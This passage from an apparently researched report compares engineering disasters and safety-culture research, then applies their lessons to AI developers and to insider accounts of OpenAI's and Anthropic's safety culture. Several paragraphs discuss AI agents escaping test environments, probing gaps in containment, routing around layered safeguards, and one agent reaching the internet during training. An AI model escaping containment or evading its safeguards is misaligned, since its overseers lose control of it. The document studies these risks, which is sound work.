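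Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes Boeing's agreement to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so the discount could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that regulators might ask for more training if they thought MCAS was new, and decided to describe it outside the company as part of an older system.

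Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not cope. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about the test. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, so that it could act at low speeds too. Its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the 2016 change.

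Boeing reassured regulators by pointing to a military tanker that already used MCAS, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). But the tanker's version, unlike the 737 MAX's, compared two sensors. Like NASA, Boeing relied on a record of past flights, which is weak evidence of safety once the design has changed.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee named production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment among the main factors.

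Between the two crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or about one every two or three years. The FAA and Boeing reminded pilots what to do if the aeroplane pushed its own nose down, and let airlines keep flying it while Boeing rewrote the software. By then they knew about a specific, deadly fault, and grounding the aircraft would have removed the danger, but they may have thought the reminder would be enough for a few months.

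Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But Indonesian investigators, who had no stake in American politics, had already criticised the single sensor and the assumptions about pilots. Boeing said it had made mistakes and learned hard lessons from them.

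Competition explains Boeing's hurry and its wish to avoid pilot training better than it explains the secrecy. Boeing reasonably feared losing a large part of its business to Airbus, but it could have used both sensors and told pilots about MCAS while competing on price. Its choices probably lost it money in the end, since the crashes and the grounding of the fleet cost it billions of dollars.

### The Titan submersible

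Titan was a small submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. A ticket cost $250,000 (Bahgat, 2025, *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable*). On 18 June 2023 its hull collapsed, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, who had designed the submersible and ran OceanGate, the company that operated it.

Titan's hull was made largely of carbon fibre, which is lighter than the metal used in most deep-sea submersibles but behaves less predictably under pressure. An independent body normally checks the design and construction of a new submersible, but Rush refused this for Titan. GeekWire reported that he argued publicly that his technology was too innovative for the standard process. The company also called its paying customers "mission specialists", which helped it avoid rules about passengers.

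The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how OceanGate treated a senior employee who objected. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, inspected Titan in January 2018 and gave Rush a report listing 26 items that needed attention. They met for two hours the next day, and Lochridge asked for more tests of the hull. OceanGate fired him four days later. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. The agency had a backlog and never began its investigation. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December 2018 because the legal fight had exhausted him and his wife. More than 20 submersible experts also signed a letter that year urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices.

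Another objection did work for a while. During a dive in April 2019, an experienced submersible pilot heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He warned Rush that the material there might be breaking down. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic, and Rush agreed to test the hull further. A month later, a crack about four feet long appeared in the hull. Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks, but the director opposed this, and OceanGate eventually replaced the hull. The company blamed the cancelled expedition on problems with its support ship and did not tell customers about the crack.

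By 2023 OceanGate had nobody in the director's job. Rush had said that sensors in the new hull would give plenty of warning, because renewed noise from a hull that had gone quiet would signal danger. During the 2022 season the hull did become noisy again, and after one dive the strain measurements changed too, but OceanGate did not properly analyse the readings. It was also short of money, so it stored Titan outdoors for most of a Canadian winter and then hired a cheaper ship. That ship had to tow Titan across the Atlantic, which made inspection very difficult.

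The investigators found that Rush "exerted full control over every facet of the company's operations and engineering decisions", as quoted in Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*. They did not identify pride as a cause, and his need for money clearly mattered as well. But he rejected advice from people who knew more than he did about deep-sea hulls, and his willingness to risk his own life is good evidence that he trusted his design. The most telling comparison is between 2019, when a senior engineer was there to say no to him, and 2023, when Rush had the same character and ambitions but no such engineer.

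The Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable and that Rush had been negligent. If he had survived, its investigators would have recommended that prosecutors consider a criminal case against him. OceanGate, which has closed down, offered its condolences and said that it had cooperated with the inquiry, according to Michigan Public (2025).

### Which decisions were reckless?

In each case, the people who understood the danger best had too little power to stop the project, and the people who wanted to continue had something to gain.

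| | Challenger | 737 MAX | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the problem? | Engineers and middle managers at Thiokol and Marshall, but not all of NASA's top officials | Some of Boeing's engineers, pilots and managers, but not the airlines' pilots | Rush and his senior staff, but not most passengers |
| Who objected? | Thiokol's engineers | A few employees, including an engineer who asked in 2015 about relying on one sensor | Lochridge, a director of engineering and outside experts |
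| What happened to the objection? | Thiokol's managers overruled it under pressure from NASA | Boeing kept the single sensor | OceanGate fired and sued Lochridge, but listened to the engineering director in 2019 |
| Who gained from going ahead? | NASA kept to its schedule, and Thiokol pleased its main customer | Boeing kept its sales and avoided paying for training | OceanGate kept its customers and its hope of new investment |

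Rush fits the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness best. People had told him repeatedly, in writing and in person, that he might kill someone, and safer hulls were available. He may have talked himself out of believing the warnings, which would make him negligent rather than reckless. But he exaggerated his tests and safety margins to the people who dived with him, and he would have had less reason to do so if he had been sure that the true record was reassuring. The Coast Guard's report refers to a "reckless disregard for safety", according to The Nightly's *OceanGate Titan submarine disaster report 2025* (2025). But the crime its investigators had in mind requires only negligence, so their legal conclusion doesn't settle whether he was reckless.

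Boeing is harder to judge because different people knew different things. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The following year, a jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, of fraud. Misleading a regulator to avoid the cost of training is dishonest, but it isn't the same as knowingly risking a crash, and some of those involved may have thought MCAS harmless. The decision to keep the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash comes closer to recklessness, and the FAA shared responsibility for it.

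According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Rogers Commission thought managers "had known (or should have known)" about the dangerous joints. The law treats these as two different kinds of blame. If Vaughan is right, most of the managers who accepted damage between 1981 and 1985 were at worst negligent. The Thiokol executives who overruled their own engineers the night before the launch are more open to the charge of recklessness, because they had just heard a specific warning and could have avoided the risk by waiting for warmer weather.

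The most reckless of these decisions caused the fewest deaths. Titan killed all five people aboard, while the 737 MAX killed 346 because airlines used it to carry ordinary passengers. A reckless person usually has much more trouble getting control of a large, dangerous system than someone who follows accepted procedures, because colleagues, customers and regulators will often refuse to cooperate with him. If the procedures allow the danger to grow, punishing or replacing individuals may achieve little. Most of the managers responsible for the Challenger launch had left NASA by 2003, when the agency made a similar mistake with Columbia.

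### The disasters that did not happen

Anyone who studies only disasters risks repeating the mistake NASA's managers made when they left out the undamaged flights. Suppose 90 per cent of engineering organisations sometimes waive their safety rules, and these waivers have no effect on accidents. Investigators would still find waived rules in about nine disasters out of ten. To learn whether waivers are dangerous, investigators would also need to know how common waivers are at organisations that have had no disaster. NASA had waived requirements for many other critical parts of the shuttle, and most of those parts never failed.

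Ignored objections have the same problem. On almost any large project, some engineers think that a part is unsafe, and managers who stopped work for every objection would never finish. We remember Boisjoly and Lochridge because they were right, and investigators rarely write reports about engineers who predicted failures that never happened. Knowing the outcome also makes earlier warnings look clearer than they did at the time. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes this "hindsight bias" as a tendency to focus on what an operator did wrong instead of what would have seemed logical in the circumstances.

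These cases are stronger evidence where we can compare them with a similar case. Airbus faced the same competition as Boeing and also put bigger engines on an old design, but its A320neo has had no comparable crashes. So competition alone did not cause the two Boeing crashes. Part of the difference was luck, since the Airbus stood higher off the ground and had more room for the new engines, so Boeing had a harder problem to solve under the same pressure.

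The U.S. Coast Guard says other commercial submersibles have a strong safety record partly because of the deep-sea safety practices that OceanGate avoided with Titan. That record is better evidence for outside certification than Titan's own history, because one accident can't show what certification prevents. It is not conclusive, because builders who agree to outside inspection may already be more careful.

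## What does a strong safety culture consist of, and does it prevent accidents?

After a disaster, investigators often recommend a better safety culture. The term comes from the nuclear industry's response to the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet leadership had pressed the industry to build reactors quickly. On the day before the explosion, the plant put off a safety test for many hours to keep supplying power. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the reactor had become, as Kroll and colleagues describe.

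The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked its expert panel, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, to review the 1986 Chernobyl accident. In its report that year, the panel introduced the term "safety culture" and mostly blamed the operators for breaking rules. In 1992 it revised this view and put more weight on the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods, which should have shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Soviet designers had known this for years without properly warning the operators, so the designers' safety culture was at fault as well as the plant's.

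The panel's fourth report, INSAG-4, published as the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that, "as an overriding priority", gives nuclear safety issues the attention "warranted by their significance". In practice, managers must put safety above production schedules and employ enough people to work without haste. A large organisation also needs an internal unit that checks safety independently and reports to senior managers. Following good procedures mechanically is not enough. The panel expected everyone in the industry to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

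The definition describes what a good culture achieves, which makes it hard to test whether culture prevents accidents. After any accident, an investigator can say that some issue did not get the attention it deserved and conclude that the culture was weak. Researchers therefore have to define culture by something other than what it achieves.

### Five habits of reliable organisations

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. They called these high reliability organisations. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they were interested in catastrophes that seemed to have organisational causes. They and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electricity grid.

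Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised the findings in 1999 as five habits. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists practices that go with each:

1. Reliable organisations are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses and suspect that a long quiet period means they have stopped looking hard enough. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent all its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day it honoured the seaman at a ceremony.
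2. They are reluctant to simplify. They hire people with different training, rotate jobs and hold adversarial reviews, in which colleagues try to find fault with the accepted explanation of a strange event.
3. They pay close attention to operations. A small group always follows what the whole system is doing and checks whether its known inputs explain its behaviour.
4. They prepare to recover from surprises. Teams practise combining familiar procedures in new ways, so that they can cope when no manual covers the problem.
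5. They let the person with the relevant expertise decide, whatever that person's rank. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, were surprised by how flexible a carrier's crew was despite its steep formal hierarchy. Even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations.

The Berkeley researchers chose these organisations for their good safety records, which is as one-sided as studying only disasters. The aircraft carriers and power companies they studied also faced little risk of losing customers to a faster competitor by being careful.

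### How the US Navy certifies submarines

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Of those tested, 14 per cent were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. At least one probably failed at depth. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

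Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in. Engineers mark every part that matters for this aim on a set of drawings. Anyone who works on one of those parts must produce a signed record, such as a weld form or a pressure test result. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence" and will not certify a part without them, however good the work was. A repair team that later opens a certified system must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition. Auditors inspect the submarines, the shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters.

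Three independent offices have to agree to certify a submarine before it goes to sea. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, the technical authority sets the engineering standards, and the safety office audits the work. Any of them can stop the certification until the others have resolved its concern, so a manager with a deadline cannot waive a standard alone.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. When Sullivan testified in 2003, it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified one. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect a little, because losses had already become rarer. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost only three submarines, about one every six years. At that rate, it would have been expected to lose about seven over the next 40 years, but it lost only one, which was uncertified. The chance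 of so few losses would have been about 1 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation, although submarines also improved in other ways. SUBSAFE doesn't cover every danger. In 2012 an arsonist set fire to USS Miami in a shipyard, and the Navy scrapped it.

The one loss was USS Scorpion, in 1968. Kroll and colleagues count Scorpion as a SUBSAFE ship and write that the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner, but Sullivan told Congress that it was not certified and that SUBSAFE probably would not have saved it. The cause of the sinking is still disputed. If the Navy did postpone the work, Scorpion shows that even a good certification programme can't protect a ship if its owners rush it back into service without the safety work.

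The programme deteriorated in the 1980s. A review found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy's auditors noticed the decline before the Navy lost a submarine. Staff now listen every year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened.

### Confidential reports from pilots

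On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to other airlines.

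The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Experienced aviation staff read each report and may telephone the sender for more detail. They then remove anything that could identify the sender and add many of the reports to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

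A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule has a strong reason to report it to NASA. If she does so within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine her or suspend her licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. NASA has received well over a million reports.

NASA can't use the reports to calculate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. A rise in reports may mean that there is more danger or that people trust the reporting system more. Amy Edmondson studied hospital nursing units in the 1990s and expected the better-led ones to have fewer medication errors. But their recorded error rates were higher, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to speak up. If a company rewards teams for having few incidents, they may stop reporting them.

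Air travel has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to reporting. After the same TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

### Will complex systems fail anyway?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply.

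Perrow thought that accidents like this were bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled one, trouble spreads quickly and there is little time to stop it. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), Perrow believed that these properties require conflicting kinds of management. People need freedom to improvise when a system behaves unexpectedly, but they need central control when a delay or a wrong move would spread the damage. High reliability researchers reply that a carrier's crew has both, because everyone shares the same goals and training but makes many decisions on the spot.

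Safety equipment can add to the complexity. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described an incident during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off an alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off. Sagan had expected his research to support the optimists, but his conclusions were closer to Perrow's.

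Part of the disagreement is about time. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year will have one eventually, but the chance over 40 years is only 0.4 per cent. If there are 400 such plants, the chance that at least one has an accident in that time is about 80 per cent. So both sides could be right, one about the industry as a whole and the other about a single plant. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered a core meltdown. That is about one meltdown in every 4,000 reactor-years, which is rare but more than twice the rate of 1 in 10,000.

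Williams and Yampolskiy also report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories. Shrivastava's group argues that a good culture slows the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. But if people have drifted too far from their written procedures when an emergency suddenly requires close coordination, they face the kind of accident Perrow described.

To decide between the theories, researchers would have to score the cultures of many organisations that run the same technology, then wait to see which ones had accidents. If the high scorers had far fewer, culture would matter a great deal. If accidents depended mainly on how complex and tightly coupled each system was, Perrow would be right. Explanations made after the fact can't settle this, because a supporter of high reliability theory can always claim that an organisation that had an accident had stopped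 being reliable, and a supporter of Perrow can claim that one with a clean record hasn't been running long enough.

### Does safety climate predict injuries?

Disasters are too rare for a large study of this kind, but injuries at work are not. Researchers ask workers how seriously their managers take safety, then compare the answers, which they call the "safety climate", with injury records. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined many such studies and found a correlation of about −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that a better climate went perfectly with fewer injuries. For individual workers' impressions of the climate, the correlation was only about −0.14.

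But injuries can also change people's answers. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt may decide that management doesn't care about safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, examined each direction separately in another meta-analysis. An organisation's safety climate had a correlation of about −0.24 with later injuries, while injuries had a slightly stronger correlation, about −0.29, with later climate. If both measures follow a bell curve, −0.24 means that 58 per cent of organisations with a below-average climate would have above-average injuries, compared with 42 per cent of the rest. That difference would be worthwhile, but many organisations with a good climate would still have many injuries.

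Unreported injuries make the relationship between safety climate and injuries harder to measure. If workers in a poor safety climate hide a larger share of their injuries, the records make those workplaces look safer than they are, and the studies underestimate the effect.

Later research has not settled whether a better safety climate causes better safety outcomes. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls climate a "robust predictor of safety outcomes", citing both meta-analyses. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a 2025 study, found a strong link between climate and safety performance but called for more research on causality. An earlier experiment by the psychologist Dov Zohar (2002) gives better evidence. He gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and climate scores rose.

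These studies mostly concern everyday injuries, which may have little to do with the risk of a catastrophe. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that its refineries were well protected against fires and explosions. An AI company could likewise have well-behaved chatbots and happy customers while its most capable models became harder to contain.

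### What AI companies can copy

Kroll and colleagues think that AI developers exaggerate how different their technology is. Large technology companies already keep complicated, constantly changing software running with very few interruptions, through a discipline called site reliability engineering. Its main tool is the "error budget". A service that has to work 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until the service is reliable again. This works because senior managers agree to the limit before they have a particular launch to defend.

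The method suits outages, which are common enough to count and cost the company money. A monthly budget for catastrophes would make no sense. But a developer could apply the same idea to near misses by deciding in advance that if an agent gets out of its test environment, all similar work stops until engineers know why.

Near misses may even be easier to study in AI than in aviation, because a developer can record everything an agent does, then put copies of the same model in the same situation a thousand times. Sharing the findings is harder. AI companies need to hear about their rivals' failures, just as TWA's pilots needed to know about United's near miss, but each company has commercial and legal reasons not to disclose its own.

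Developers could also copy SUBSAFE's separation of powers, so that the person responsible for a launch date cannot approve a safety exception alone. Kroll and colleagues stress that letting people object achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that certain objections will be decisive. Appointing an official critic may not help either. In experiments, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not genuine or teammates saw it as a formality.

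For the same reason, Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a component that a company can add. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for thinking of culture as an operating system they could install. A developer could set up a reporting line, a safety office and regular emergency exercises in a few weeks. But if it then denied a promotion to the first engineer who delayed a launch, her colleagues would learn more from that than from the exercises.

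### What doesn't carry over

SUBSAFE depends on a stable design. The Navy keeps a submarine for decades and can compare each part with a drawing. AI companies release new models every few months, and training changes billions of numbers inside a model in ways that no engineer specified. A developer can document its data and tests as carefully as the Navy documents a weld, but it has no drawing of what a sound model should look like inside.

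Engineers can calculate how deep a submarine can safely dive, but they cannot calculate a similar limit for an AI model. They may discover a dangerous ability only when somebody finds a way to bring it out. Safeguards are also harder to rely on with AI. If four independent barriers each stop 90 per cent of random faults, only one fault in 10,000 gets through all four. Unlike a random fault, an AI agent can keep looking for a way out, and it may find a route that avoids several barriers at once.

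Kroll and colleagues give these differences little weight, partly because they study AI systems already in use and reject speculation about future ones. Their comparison with older industries fits a faulty medical AI model better than an agent that looks for gaps in its containment.

For that kind of agent, Perrow's theory instead suggests removing connections so that trouble can't spread. OpenAI did this in October 2026 when it cut off internet access during frontier training. The change protects outsiders even if the staff watching the agents get tired or complacent.

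AI developers also lack the decades of accident data that let aviation and nuclear engineers check their estimates. Suppose a company wanted to be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that a frontier model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe was below 1 in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe, counting each model's years separately. With 50 models in use at any time, that would take 600 years, and the early data would come from models very different from the later ones.

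## What do insiders and outside assessors say about safety culture at AI companies?

Outsiders learn about an AI company's safety culture mostly from people who have left it. The fullest recent account comes from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

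Robinson focused on culture more than on whether OpenAI had broken its rules. He wanted to look deeper than "specific rules or new laws", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. In his view, people who have succeeded through extreme confidence lack the humility the technology requires, so they start with "unimpeded optimism" that they can solve problems as they arise.

### The dispute over learning by release

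OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson called this trial and error, and wrote that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He said the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable. He also said that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face were typical of the industry because people work so fast and loosely.

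He wanted frontier developers to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. These places have several layers of protection and plan slowly, so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from these older fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. Nobody knows how long that science will take, so meeting this second request could mean a long delay.

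OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. A spokesperson said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had just done both, stopping training for 11 days and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The shelved model is good evidence for the spokesperson's claim, but the pause is more ambiguous because OpenAI stopped only after an agent had got onto the internet, which is the pattern Robinson described.

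*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes at length a March 2025 post in which OpenAI defended iterative deployment. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. On that view, developers can only practise for the leap, so they treat existing systems with more caution than their power warrants. OpenAI thought it had done this in 2019, when it withheld the language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also argued that releases give society time to adapt.

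Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of using a post to rewrite its history. He regarded its cautious release of GPT-2 as an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in stages during 2019 and shared what it learned along the way. He also objected that the post favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

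OpenAI and Robinson could both be right about the trend. Suppose a launch has a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure, which would do $10 million of damage. The lessons from each launch cut the chance of failure at the next one by 30 per cent, but each new model can do twice as much damage. The expected damage then grows by 40 per cent per launch (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). After ten more launches, the chance of failure has fallen to about 0.6 per cent, so the company's record looks excellent. But a failure would now do about $10 billion of damage, and the expected damage has risen from $2 million to about $58 million. It stops growing only if the lessons from each launch at least halve the chance of failure. If a failure were irreversible, nobody could use its lessons.

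Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that the safety practices of nuclear power and aviation came out of disasters that killed thousands of people. AI companies can copy those practices without repeating the disasters, but they will still face problems that no older industry had. For example, OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model, and staff found them only by using the model inside the company. Some learning from use therefore seems unavoidable. It is harder to decide how many people and outside computers a developer should expose to such failures while it learns.

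### Altman's dismissal and the exit agreements

Robinson wrote that he was joining a "parade of former colleagues". The public dispute about safety at OpenAI goes back to the board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a later *Atlantic* article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to that article, Ilya Sutskever told three other directors that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". The board had also found that Altman hadn't been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases.

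OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. Sutskever himself had joined the staff who called for Altman's return.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* interprets the staff's reaction as a choice between a slow, cautious laboratory and a conventional start-up, and says the vast majority preferred the start-up. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis put at risk an imminent sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

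When Jan Leike of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety had left by August. He said they had given up individually, without coordinating. At least one of them, co-founder John Schulman, gave a different reason. He said he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported this work. Leike also joined Anthropic, so some of OpenAI's best-known critics went on to work for a competitor.

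Until 2024, many former OpenAI employees risked losing a great deal of money if they criticised the company. Since at least 2019, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was often most of their total pay. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024.

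Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises. Piper then published company documents with such provisions that Altman had signed. He may not have read them closely, but his signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know about the clause. Because of the agreements, the silence of people who left before 2024 is also not evidence that they were content.

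### Resignations in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI and called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He worried that even a company that wanted to be responsible would face rivals willing to cut corners. He was criticising the race more than OpenAI's habits, and a developer with an excellent safety culture could face the same problem.

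Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew (2026) noted that he was also worried about crises other than AI and planned to study poetry. Later that month, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but Sharma did not connect the two events.

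In the same week as Sharma's letter, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over the company's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the ads and that they would not influence the model's answers. Hitzig expected the company to abandon these promises once it depended on the revenue. Her concern was privacy, not human extinction, but her reasoning also fits what happened to several safety promises.

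Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September carries extra weight because he had also worked at OpenAI and accused both companies. Staff at both companies then spoke frankly, which is some evidence of openness. Evan Hubinger agreed in public that AI could kill everyone, and kept his job at Anthropic. Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, posted that he thought the chance was above 10 per cent. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

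Turnover among safety leaders may do more practical harm than public criticism, because a new leader may drop a check without knowing why the previous one insisted on it. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band whose drummers keep dying. Leike left in May 2024 and Brundage that October. Andrea Vallone, who led research on safety and mental health, left a year later. OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, has since left too.

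The best-known criticism of xAI came from competitors. When the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Barak acknowledged that he worked for a rival, and Marks acknowledged that other companies, including his own, had problems with their release practices. Their competing interests make little difference here, because anyone could check that xAI had published no report. Dan Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but this did not address the criticism that it had published no report.

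### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang. The company told AFP that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation helping to analyse OpenAI's models (cited in Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*).

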